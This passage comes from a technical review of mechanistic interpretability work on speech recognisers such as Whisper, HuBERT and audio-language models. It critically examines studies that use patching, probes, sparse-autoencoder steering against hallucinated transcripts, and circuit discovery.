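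Huo and Dunbar tested HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 more directly. They subtracted each phone's average from its activations, then trained a probe to identify which of 8,217 words each position belonged to. In the best layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. When they subtracted averages for sequences of three phones, accuracy dropped for words of three to six phones but stayed well above chance. A speech encoder can evidently represent a whole word at each of its positions, not just the few phones nearby. This makes it more plausible that Whisper's encoder forms expectations about words, although they did not test Whisper and make no claim about meaning. The idea may well be right, but the noise patches add little evidence for it.

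### Stopping a loop

When a speaker says "hey" ten times, Whisper may write it hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings from Common Voice that tend to cause such loops. In each decoder layer, they either set the output of the cross-attention, self-attention or feed-forward block to zero or replaced it with the same block's output on a clean recording of ordinary speech without repetition.

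Only patching cross-attention made a measurable difference. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped a further 13%. Yet head 13 of layer 18, one of 640 cross-attention heads, had a reported effect of 78.1% on its own.

The numbers are consistent if the 13% includes only loops that patching layer 23 failed to stop. Patching layer 18 alone could then stop many more. If all the figures are shares of the same recordings, and 89% is the combined total, the overlap is 76 + 78.1 − 89 = 65.1%. Either patch alone would then stop roughly two thirds of the loops, so neither layer would be the only one that matters.

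The 78.1% may not be a share of the 102 recordings, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of them. 79 recordings would be 77.5%, and 80 would be 78.4%. The figure might be a share of a different total, or it might measure how much repetition fell. Glazer and colleagues also describe the combined 89% as a share of the corrected examples, not of all 102.

This is still better evidence than the "white lice" experiment. The same intervention on self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect, so breaking a loop takes more than an arbitrary disturbance of the decoder, though an arbitrary disturbance of cross-attention might be enough.

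Glazer and colleagues chose the layers and the head on the same 102 recordings that they used to score them, which inflates the scores. The size of the inflation depends on how often the other heads stop loops. If every head stopped loops 10% of the time on average, the best of 640 would reach about 20% by chance, and if the average were 50%, the best would reach about 65%. Head 13's 78% is well above both, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but without the rates for other heads, readers can't judge how unusual head 13 is.

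*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports a stronger test on models that accept images. It gives results for selected heads on 500 new cases, alongside results for random groups of the same size. Removing random heads left the hallucination rate almost unchanged.

A patch that stops a loop may still produce an incorrect transcript, because it gives the decoder information about a different recording and could introduce other mistakes. Glazer and colleagues write that interventions on these components could suppress errors "without degrading core performance", but they give no word error rates for the patched transcripts or for ordinary speech.

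One proposed explanation for loops is that the decoder first loses its connection with the audio and then keeps continuing its own text. During one loop, the output of layer 18's cross-attention peaked and then declined, while its self-attention output stayed high. This explanation would fit with Yeh and colleagues' finding that some cross-attention heads follow the words through a recording, but one plotted loop is weak evidence.

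For hallucination on recordings without speech, Wang and colleagues found evidence implicating self-attention instead. Masking only head 1, in all 32 layers at once, reduced hallucination by more than 30%. The two failures may have different mechanisms, but the tests also differ in strength, because Glazer and colleagues changed one layer at a time.

Comparisons between recognisers also implicate the decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports the words that models added when 30% of the audio was masked:

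| Model | Added words | Share from repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Recogniser built on the language model Qwen3 | 1,353 | 3% |

Wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-generating decoder, had under 2% repetition. Loops were common again in Granite, a recogniser that uses a language model as its decoder but compresses the audio heavily. So the decoder may produce the loops, but they also depend on the encoder's output.

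### Decoding unfinished layers

Glazer and colleagues also looked at when the final word emerges, using two methods that read intermediate layers as if they were the last. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the residual stream after each decoder layer. This step turns a vector into a score for every token. They ran it on 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the probability of the token the model eventually wrote stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply.

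Readings from the earliest layers are hard to trust. After layer 1, Whisper's top token has a probability of about 1, which soon falls to almost 0. These vectors are probably not yet in a form that the final step can decode. It would be more useful to run the lens on the 153 errors, to see whether "lice" ranks above "rice" in some layers before falling below it.

The second method, the encoder lens, skips the rest of the encoder. It normalises the output of an intermediate encoder layer and passes it straight to the decoder. Glazer and colleagues tried this on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, with these results for Whisper:

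| Encoder layer | Typical transcript |
|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | Mostly empty, or only punctuation |
| 20 to 27 | Sometimes a fluent sentence that matches only the start of the recording |
| 27 to 30 | Often a repetition loop, in about 60% of recordings |
| 31 and 32 | A fluent, grammatical transcript |

For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

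Layer 15 may still hold information about words when its transcript is empty, because the decoder was trained to read only the final layer. Qwen2-Audio has the same encoder, but its decoder produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer for 390 of the 400 recordings. Glazer and colleagues suspect that it memorised the sentence from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. The strange transcripts therefore reveal at least as much about each decoder as about the shared encoder.

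The decoder was intact, yet it fell into repetition loops when it received vectors from encoder layer 30. Unfamiliar encoder output can evidently start a loop. Patching the decoder's cross-attention might stop the same loop, so a successful patch doesn't necessarily show where the error began.

### Patching sound back into silence

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from a good recording into a useless one. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced the audio with silence and then restored selected activations from a run on the real recording to find where information about the sound reaches the text the model is processing. They tested DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral with multiple-choice questions about an animal, a speaker's emotion or gender, or a language.

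They measured the effect with a recovery rate, based on the probability $P$ of the correct answer in each run:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{silence}}}.$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with the recording, 0.3 with silence and 0.6 after the patch, the recovery rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

The first experiment restored all the text positions in one layer of the language model. The audio positions still held silence, so later layers could get information about the sound only from the text positions. The recovery rate therefore measures how much of that information the text positions had collected by that layer.

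| Models | How the recovery rate changes with depth |
|---|---|
| DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5 | Rises gradually and levels off after layer 15 for most properties |
| Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio | Stays near zero in the early layers, then rises sharply somewhere between about layers 18 and 31 |
| Voxtral | Reaches its maximum earlier than the others, for example on emotion and gender |

The rate has to approach 1 by the last layer, because patching there copies the activation from which the model computes its answer, so only the layer at which the rate rises is informative.

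The same caution applies to the second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues restored one text position at a time. Recovery was highest at the last position before the answer, which they describe as a bottleneck where the model retrieves information from the audio. This is partly due to the model's design, since in the final layer no other position can affect the answer. The smaller but more interesting peaks in the middle layers fell on the words that list the possible answers, for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in the DeSTA models and Voxtral. The model seems to gather relevant information from the audio at those words before it reaches the end of the question.

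Silence, which Chen and colleagues chose because they consider it neutral, still indicates to a model that nobody is speaking. It also narrows the test. The silent input is almost the same every time, so a model should give much the same answer to a given question, and Chen and colleagues excluded the cases in which that answer was correct. If a model answers "male" to silence, its results for gender come only from recordings of women.

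Patching experiments can use a failed run on real audio instead of silence. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) examines audio-language models that lose track of sounds from earlier in a conversation, and patches activations from successful runs into failed ones. Moving the activation from the layer where a probe worked best to a layer eight lower improved results by at most 7 percentage points. But the donor example belonged to the same class as the failed one, so a successful patch may simply supply the answer. To explain an error like "white rice", the donor would have to supply only one ingredient of the right answer, such as a clear "l" or a neutral context, and leave the model to compute the rest.

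## Can changing features stop Whisper from inventing speech?

Whisper can also write text when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists transcripts such as "thank you" for a jackhammer, "so" for an idling engine and "the train is coming up" for a car horn.

These errors can do harm because a reader can't tell an invented sentence from a real one. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with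 aphasia tend to do.

Invented speech likely has two causes that work together. Nobody checked Whisper's training transcripts, so some music or noise was probably paired with unrelated text. The decoder has also learned which words tend to follow which. When the encoder's output contains little evidence for any word, the decoder still computes a most likely next token, and that token tends to come from a phrase that was common in training.

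The invented text is very repetitive, which fits this account. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that large-v3 wrote words for almost all of 4,421 clips in which a voice detector found no speech. Exact matches to a list of known hallucinations, such as "thank you for watching", made up 53.6% of its outputs. That phrase is common at the end of web videos, but the study did not trace it to particular training recordings.

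### Two filters that have to agree

Whisper has a built-in defence against inventing speech, based on two values it computes for each segment. The first is the no-speech probability, which the decoder assigns to its no-speech marker. The second is the average log-probability of the tokens it generated, a measure of the model's confidence in them. By default, Whisper discards a segment only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

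Suppose Whisper transcribes jackhammer noise as "thank you" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The average log-probability is (−0.22 − 0.36) / 2 = −0.29, which is well above −1, so Whisper keeps the text even if the no-speech probability is 0.95.

In a June 2026 follow-up to *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues write that hallucinations often pass both tests, with high confidence and a low no-speech probability. Their figures for Whisper small suggest that confidence is the bigger problem. In *AudioSAE*, the no-speech probability was below 0.5 for only 27% of the sound events in FSD50K, but about 81% of FSD50K clips passed in the follow-up, which applied both conditions. The studies used slightly different thresholds and selections of clips, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. On roughly half of the clips, the no-speech probability seems to have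 correctly indicated that there was no speech, but the confidence condition overrode it.

Published hallucination rates therefore depend heavily on the conditions a study applies. The table gives rates for unmodified Whisper on the city sounds in UrbanSound8K.

| What counts as a hallucination | Study | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text at all | Wang and colleagues | Not tested | 99.97% |
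| The clip passes Whisper's combined rule | Aparin and colleagues, follow-up | 67.09% | 95.98% |
| Text remains after discarding every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 12.33% | 76.08% |

### Can probes detect invented text?

Glazer and colleagues found that the decoder of Whisper large-v3 contains better information about speech than the filters use. They collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. Linear probes on the residual stream at the last token separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28 and with 99.17% accuracy in layer 31. An accuracy of 99.17% would fit two errors in 240 test recordings. With a test set of that size, even a layer with a perfect score could have a true error rate of about 1%.

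But by the last token, the decoder has already written its transcript and can attend to it, so a probe there might distinguish "thank you" from a sentence in an audiobook from the text alone. Glazer and colleagues don't report matching the two groups by length or wording in this experiment. Recordings of people really saying "thank you" would be a useful control.

They also trained probes to distinguish good transcripts of real speech from bad ones. For LibriSpeech, they selected 150 recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and the 200 with the highest word error rates. The best probe, in layer 22, was right 93.4% of the time. Most of the accuracies in their appendix are multiples of 1/90, so the test set probably had 90 recordings, of which this probe classified 84 correctly. The probe in layer 28 classified only one fewer correctly, so layer 22 is not clearly the best layer.

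The best accuracy was 88.1% on Common Voice. For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was 70.2% on LibriSpeech and 83.6% on Common Voice. Glazer and colleagues call the bad transcripts hallucinations, but ordinary mishearing can also cause a high error rate on real speech. The task is also easier than monitoring a recogniser in daily use because it leaves out the recordings between the two extremes.

### Steering with 100 features

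If Whisper contains information about whether anyone is speaking and still writes text, changing its activations might help. Aparin and colleagues tried this in *AudioSAE* by steering the encoder of Whisper small:

1. They ran Whisper on recordings without speech and labelled each one a hallucination if its no-speech probability was below 0.5.
2. They trained a logistic regression classifier to predict this label from the SAE features, which gave every feature $j$ a coefficient $\beta_j$.
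3. They kept the 100 features with the largest coefficients, ignoring the sign.
4. They built a direction $s$ with $s_j = -\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$ for those features and zero for the rest. A feature that predicts hallucination gets −1, and a feature that predicts the opposite gets +1.
5. While Whisper ran, they encoded its activations $h$ as features $f(h)$, added the direction with strength $\alpha$, and decoded the result:

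$$\tilde{h} = \hat{x}\big(f(h) + \alpha s\big).$$

The classifier was about as accurate with 100 features as with all 6,144. The paper places the intervention at the last encoder layer in one table and after the eighth layer in the appendix, so it isn't clear which layer the results come from.

The method can push features below zero, not just switch them off. For example, if a feature that predicts hallucination has a value of 0.4 at one position and 0 at the next, setting $\alpha = 1$ changes these to −0.6 and −1, values that the SAE's encoder would not normally produce.

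For comparison, Aparin and colleagues tried a plain steering vector, the difference between Whisper's average activations on clips where it hallucinated and clips where it didn't, scaled to length 1. The table gives the false positive rate (their term for the share of clips with a no-speech probability below 0.5) and the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings. The figures come from the appendix and differ by up to 0.03 from those in the main text.

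| | Whisper alone | SAE inserted, no steering | Plain vector, α = 3 | 100 features, α = 1 | 100 features, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN (noise) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| FSD50K (sound events) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| WHAM | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Word error rate | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the mean false positive rate fell from 0.37 to 0.11, the 70% reduction reported in the abstract. Inserting the SAE without steering had already lowered the mean to 0.30, so steering removed about 63% of the remaining false positives.

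At $\alpha = 3$, the false positives disappeared, but Whisper could no longer transcribe speech. The paper reports no results between these two settings, so the trade-off may be more gradual than they suggest. With features selected on MUSAN instead of FSD50K, $\alpha = 3$ gave false positive rates of 0.01 to 0.04 and a word error rate of 13.9%.

Aparin and colleagues selected the features in the table using FSD50K, so MUSAN and WHAM are the better test of whether the direction works on new sounds. It works on both, but the team also chose the number of features, the strength and the source dataset by comparing results on all three collections, so some of the gain may not carry over to other recordings.

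A bigger weakness is that nobody checked the text. A clip counts as fixed once its no-speech probability reaches 0.5, even if the decoder still writes "thank you". In ordinary use, Whisper would output that text if the decoder gave it a high enough probability. Aparin and colleagues also report that steering hardly changed the no-speech probability on LibriSpeech, despite the word error rate of 98.4%, so this probability can be a poor guide to what a transcript contains.

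The comparison was not fair to the plain vector either. On WHAM, its false positive rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 to 0.32 as the strength rose from 0.5 to 1 to 3. The word error rate was still only 5.3% at 3, the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have worked better. The SAE method also makes a larger change at the same $\alpha$. If the 100 feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, they add up to a vector about 10 units long at $\alpha = 1$, whereas the plain vector was never longer than 3.

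### A larger test

The follow-up by Aparin and colleagues corrects several of these problems. It applies both of Whisper's filter conditions, adds large-v3, and uses 61,896 clips, separate from the 26,963 non-speech test clips, to choose which features to change and by how much. FSD50K and WHAM contribute different clips to each set, but UrbanSound8K appears only in the test set, so it is the strictest test of whether the method works on new sounds. About 4% of the test clips have labels such as speech or music, so a few of the "hallucinations" may be correct transcripts.

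Classifiers trained on the encoder's activations could partly predict which non-speech clips would get through the filters. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen clip that causes a hallucination above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Using SAE features instead of raw activations made little difference. Averaged over layers, the AUC for Whisper small was 0.76 from raw activations and 0.74 from SAE features, and for large-v3 it was 0.77 and 0.80.

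Aparin and colleagues then compared two ways of changing the selected features. Let $z$ be the features at one position, $\bar{z}$ their average values over a reference dataset, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry:

$$\text{additive: } z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{z}, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } z' = z \odot \alpha^{s}.$$

If a feature has an average of 0.2 and should go up ($s_j = 1$), the additive method with $\alpha = 3$ raises it by 0.6 everywhere. The multiplicative method triples it where it is active and leaves it at zero elsewhere. Only 50 features are active at a typical position, so the multiplicative method often changes nothing. In the tests, the additive method reduced hallucination more when few features were involved, and Aparin and colleagues used it from then on, with 25 features for the small model and 10 for large-v3.

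On the full test set, steering cut the small model's hallucination rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. For large-v3, the best setting reduced the rate from 86.88% to 27.33%. The table also shows the effects on speech. The last two columns cover two Chinese datasets and give character error rates, which count wrong, missing and added characters instead of words.

| Model and intervention | Hallucination | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | FLEURS Chinese | AISHELL-1 |
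|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% | 26.98% |
| Small, plain vector, layer 12 | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.25% | 32.95% |
| Small, plain vectors, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.60% | 4.98% | 10.76% | 62.38% | 39.67% |
| Small, SAE, layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% | 10.54% |
| Large-v3, plain vector, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 5.62% | 14.21% |
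| Large-v3, SAE, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3, SAE, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% | 66.24% |

For English, steering large-v3 at layer 32 alone looks like the better choice, because adding layer 26 lowered the hallucination rate by less than two points but raised the word error rate on both LibriSpeech sets by more than half. Aparin and colleagues write that steering consistently improved English transcription in the small model, but the setting that produced the headline result made it worse on all three English test sets. On FLEURS, the error rate rose from 9.60% to 12.38%.

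After steering, the small model got almost every character wrong on the Chinese dataset AISHELL-1 (a 92.98% error rate), which makes it unusable for Chinese. The abstract's claim of "small WER degradation on speech data" is true only of English. Aparin and colleagues point out that the SAE wasn't trained on Chinese speech, so even an unedited reconstruction distorts it. But this can't explain all of the damage, because inserting the SAE without steering raised the small model's error rate on AISHELL-1 only from 26.98% to 36.04%, averaged over layers. Plain vectors, which don't involve an SAE, also made the small model worse at Chinese. The steering direction evidently doesn't transfer safely from noise and English to Chinese, although Houghton and his co-authors claim that steering Whisper's features works across languages.

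Aparin and colleagues also compare steering with Calm-Whisper, a version of large-v3 with three retrained decoder heads, and conclude that steering approaches its performance. On UrbanSound8K, the hallucination rate was 19.88% with two layers steered and 15.51% with Calm-Whisper. The steering rate excludes text that the filters would discard, while Calm-Whisper's includes any text, so the gap would probably be wider if both included all text. Calm-Whisper also did less damage to English transcription.

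### Does the improvement come from the features?

Steering 25 features might seem more precise than adding one vector to the activations, but here the two are nearly the same operation. The SAE's decoder is linear, so

$$\hat{x}(z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{z}) = \hat{x}(z) + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(s \odot \bar{z}).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $z$. Apart from any rescaling of the activations, additive steering replaces each activation with its SAE reconstruction and adds the same vector at every position, whatever the sound. The method in *AudioSAE* does the same. Both comparisons therefore test one fixed vector against another, with the reconstruction as a side effect.

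The vectors differ in more than whether an SAE produced them. A classifier chose the SAE's vector, while the plain vector is a difference between averages. In the follow-up, Aparin and colleagues also tuned two settings for SAE steering but only one for the plain vector. A fairer baseline would steer along the coefficients of the classifier they had already trained on raw activations, scaled to the same length as the SAE's vector. Adding the SAE's vector to the original activations, instead of replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction, would also help and might reduce the harm to results on Chinese speech.

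The improvement is still real, but these points limit what we can conclude from it about interpretability. When Sadov ablated a feature labelled "th", he used the label to predict what would vanish from the transcript. Aparin and colleagues instead selected features that predicted hallucination. Their steering results don't depend on knowing what sounds those features respond to, so a dictionary of polysemantic features could work just as well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues from experiments on language models that SAEs can steer better than simple baselines, but it treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which doesn't require each feature to have a clear meaning.

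Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got large reductions without an SAE. They compared the decoder's activations on sounds that made Whisper hallucinate with those on sounds it correctly rejected, and used singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions in which the two groups differed most. They then removed those directions from the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the directions, each of length 1. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 1) at full strength subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it.

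In Whisper small, removing one direction out of 768 only when the no-speech probability was at least 0.15 lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 12.33% to 0.84%. The word error rate rose from 4.04% to 4.37% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and from 8.38% to 9.13% on the other LibriSpeech recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala chose the direction on a different collection of sounds, so it was not specific to the test recordings. The hallucination rates aren't comparable with those for SAE steering because the starting rates are so different, but this kind of control evidently doesn't require a sparse dictionary.

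Their study also tests a separate voice detector that removes non-speech audio before Whisper processes it, a practical baseline that both SAE studies lack. With large-v3, the average hallucination rate over three datasets was 5.24% with the detector and 4.09% with four directions removed. The detector rejected no real speech on LibriSpeech and gave word error rates of 2.67% and 4.74%, compared with 6.17% and 6.57% for removing the directions. Someone who only wants fewer invented transcripts would probably do better with the detector.

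Sentences read aloud are also an easy test of whether steering harms the transcription of real speech. A short "thank you" is riskier, because steering may suppress the phrase even when someone says it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested other versions of Whisper on common hallucinations spoken by synthetic voices. A version that rarely wrote anything over noise recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Further training of large-v3 on both noise and the spoken phrases raised recovery to 82.7% and cut the share of voice-free clips with invented words from 99.9% to 47.8%. Running the steered models on the same phrases would show whether steering helps Whisper detect when nobody is speaking or merely makes it write less.

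## Has anyone traced a circuit through an audio encoder?

A circuit claim is an explanation, so it needs more support than a steering method, which can work even if nobody understands the features it changes. Interventions need to show that a set of components and connections is both sufficient and necessary for a defined behaviour, and researchers should be able to say what each component computes.

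Suppose Whisper scores "zip" 4 points above "sip" when it hears "zip", and 4 points below when it hears "sip". To test sufficiency, a researcher gives the circuit its activations from "zip" and the rest of the model its activations from "sip". If "zip" now leads by 2.4 points, the circuit has recovered (2.4 + 4) / 8 = 80% of the difference. To test necessity, the researcher gives the circuit its activations from "sip" and the rest of the model its activations from "zip". If the circuit is necessary, the lead should fall to nearly −4.

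No published study appears to have traced a circuit through an audio encoder. Head 13 in layer 18 of Whisper's decoder affects repetition loops, but no one has traced its connections to other components. Aparin and colleagues measured how often features in neighbouring layers are active together, but this correlation does not show that one feature drives another.

### Finding a circuit by deleting the rest

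The closest attempt is by Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), who describe *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* as the first circuit discovery study for modern speech models. They applied DiscoGP, a method developed for text models, to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. DiscoGP leaves a model's weights unchanged but learns an on/off switch for every weight and every connection between components. The training loss favors settings where the part left on gives the right answers, the part switched off does no better than guessing, and as little as possible stays on.

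In three of the tasks, a classifier on top of the encoder had to identify a spoken syllable's vowel, its consonant, or whether the consonant was voiced (made with the vocal cords vibrating). The recordings came from 20 English speakers. The table gives test accuracy, and its last column is for the same search on an encoder with random weights.

| Model and task | Whole encoder | Circuit | Weights kept | Connections kept | Circuit in a random encoder |
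|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, voicing | 94.1% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| HuBERT, 15 vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 3.3% | 77.3% |
| HuBERT, 24 consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 57.4% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, 15 vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| Wav2vec 2.0, 24 consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 57.6% |

These circuits are too accurate to be good explanations of their encoders' behaviour, because a good explanation would reproduce the encoder's mistakes. The vowel circuit in wav2vec 2.0 is 30 percentage points more accurate than the whole encoder, so the two must disagree on at least 30% of the syllables.

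Wei and colleagues suggest that the switches act partly like extra training, and their results with random encoders support this. In an encoder with no pretraining, the search found a vowel classifier nearly as accurate as the whole of HuBERT and far more accurate than the whole of wav2vec 2.0, so the search can evidently create a solution as well as find an existing one. Pretraining still matters, since circuits from pretrained encoders were over 20 points better on consonants, though only about 5 points better on emotion recognition.

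Another control replaced the classifier with a fixed random one. The voicing circuit in HuBERT still reached 96.8%, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on a particular classifier. But with a random classifier, the whole encoder would presumably do little better than chance. The search must therefore have changed the encoder's output to suit the classifier, which is further evidence that it built the circuit rather than found it.

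The paper also reports no accuracy for the part that was switched off, so the necessity test is missing, and it doesn't explain what the remaining parts compute. The weights alone would be hard to interpret, because 1.7% of the transformer-layer weights in a model the size of HuBERT BASE is about 1.4 million. But by the paper's formula, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,491 possible connections, and 0.8% of those is about 260, few enough to draw and test one by one.

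To save memory, Wei and colleagues let attention heads in HuBERT receive input only from the current and previous layers, and the consonant circuit still reached 71.3% accuracy. When they limited the MLPs in the same way, consonant accuracy fell to 8.3%, while voicing accuracy stayed at 94.6%. Unless the search worked less well under this limit, MLPs need output from much earlier layers to identify a consonant, but mostly not to detect voicing.

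Pruning has raised similar doubts about circuits in text models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by jacob_drori, replicated a method that extracts circuits from language models with sparse weights, and found evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. A commenter recommends a harsher test, in which an adversary chooses which parts to remove. A circuit that works only when everything else is removed would probably fail that test.

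### Circuits that start after the encoder

Two studies of audio-language models meet other parts of the standard, but both examine the language model that receives the encoder's output. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, used closely matched pairs of synthetic recordings, such as one about "closed stations" and one about "open stations". They ranked attention heads and neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, then kept the smallest set that recovered over 80% of that effect. The set contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox, but it did not include the connections between them.

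The audio circuits generally recovered less than text circuits of the same size. Cho and colleagues conclude that audio processing is more distributed. Poor alignment could also contribute, because "open" and "closed" may take different amounts of time to say.

They then gave the models a recording and a text that contradicted each other. On the adjective pairs, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 33% of the time. Removing the text circuit raised this to 82%. They interpret this as the text circuit actively suppressing the audio, but the model had only two answers to choose from, so removing information about the text would favour the recording even without suppression. Removing the audio circuit lowered the figure from 33% to 13%. On sentences that differed by a negation, removing it raised the figure from 40% to 45%, so the results don't show that the audio circuit is necessary on every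 task.

*Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) tests connections by blocking attention between some positions in the language model while it answers multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2-Audio, blocking attention from the answer options to the audio hurt performance most around layers 8 to 12. Blocking attention from the final answer to the options mattered only after the model was trained further, and then around layers 18 to 22. This establishes a two-step route from sound to options to answer, but only between groups of positions, not between specific heads or features.

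### How transcoders connect features

SAE features are easier to name than weights, but they are hard to trace through an MLP. As Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They use a transcoder to avoid this problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual version, a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Training minimises the prediction error while keeping the number of active features small.

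Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. If feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ has encoder direction $e_t$, the direct effect of $s$ on the input to $t$ is, leaving out normalisation,

$$a_{s \to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

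With $z_s = 2$ and a dot product of 0.5, $s$ adds 1 to the input of $t$. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates such effects, including those that pass through other positions, for a model that accepts images. It deletes the weak connections, and human experts then work out a circuit from those that remain. Kim, Kim and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in vision transformers, including features for curves and spatial positions, so the lack of text doesn't by itself prevent building a circuit.

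Audio input makes the graph very large. With 50 active features at each of Whisper small's 1,500 positions and 12 layers, one recording has 900,000 active features. Even a 300-millisecond word has 9,000, not counting the padding around it. Connections between features may also be unstable, since many features don't recur when researchers retrain a dictionary.

### The audit of seven encoders

Batra and colleagues have applied transcoders to audio encoders. Their abstract on the ICML website describes an audit of seven models with SAEs, transcoders, steering, feature ablation and degraded recordings. It names only two, Whisper-S (presumably Whisper small) and CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, another abstract on the site, studies those two plus HuBERT, WavLM, UniSpeech-SAT, wav2vec 2.0 and Data2Vec-Audio, so the audit probably covers the same seven.

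Their transcoders predict the next layer's activations, not just an MLP's output. The simplest such transcoder is an SAE with a different target. It takes one layer's activations $h_\ell$ as input and is trained to minimise $\lVert h_{\ell+1} - \hat{h}_{\ell+1} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{h}_{\ell+1}$ is its prediction of the next layer's activations $h_{\ell+1}$. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $h_{\ell+1}$ that the prediction explains, and a perfect score is 1.

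The best $R^2$ in the audit was .998, yet Whisper-S had "zero class-monosemantic routing". The abstract doesn't define this phrase, but it most likely means that any transcoder feature in Whisper-S that carried information about one class, such as dog barks, from one layer to the next also carried information about other classes.

A high $R^2$ can come cheaply because the residual stream carries each layer's input over to the next. Write the next layer as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u$, where $u$ is what the layer adds, and let $q$ be the variance of $u$ as a share of the variance of $h_{\ell+1}$. A transcoder that merely rebuilds its input and ignores the layer's computation has an $R^2$ of $1 - q$. The share of $u$ that a transcoder explains is

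$$1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{q}.$$

For an $R^2$ of .998, this share is 99% if $q$ is 20%, 80% if $q$ is 1%, and 0% if $q$ is 0.2%. Reporting the share for each layer, or the score from copying the input unchanged, would show how much of the computation the transcoders captured. Predicting only the MLP's output avoids the problem, because the target then excludes the input.

A transcoder may predict $u$ well but use a different computation from the original model's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such a transcoder can fail on unfamiliar data, and describes a remedy called Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty when small changes to the input affect the transcoder's output and the original model's output differently.

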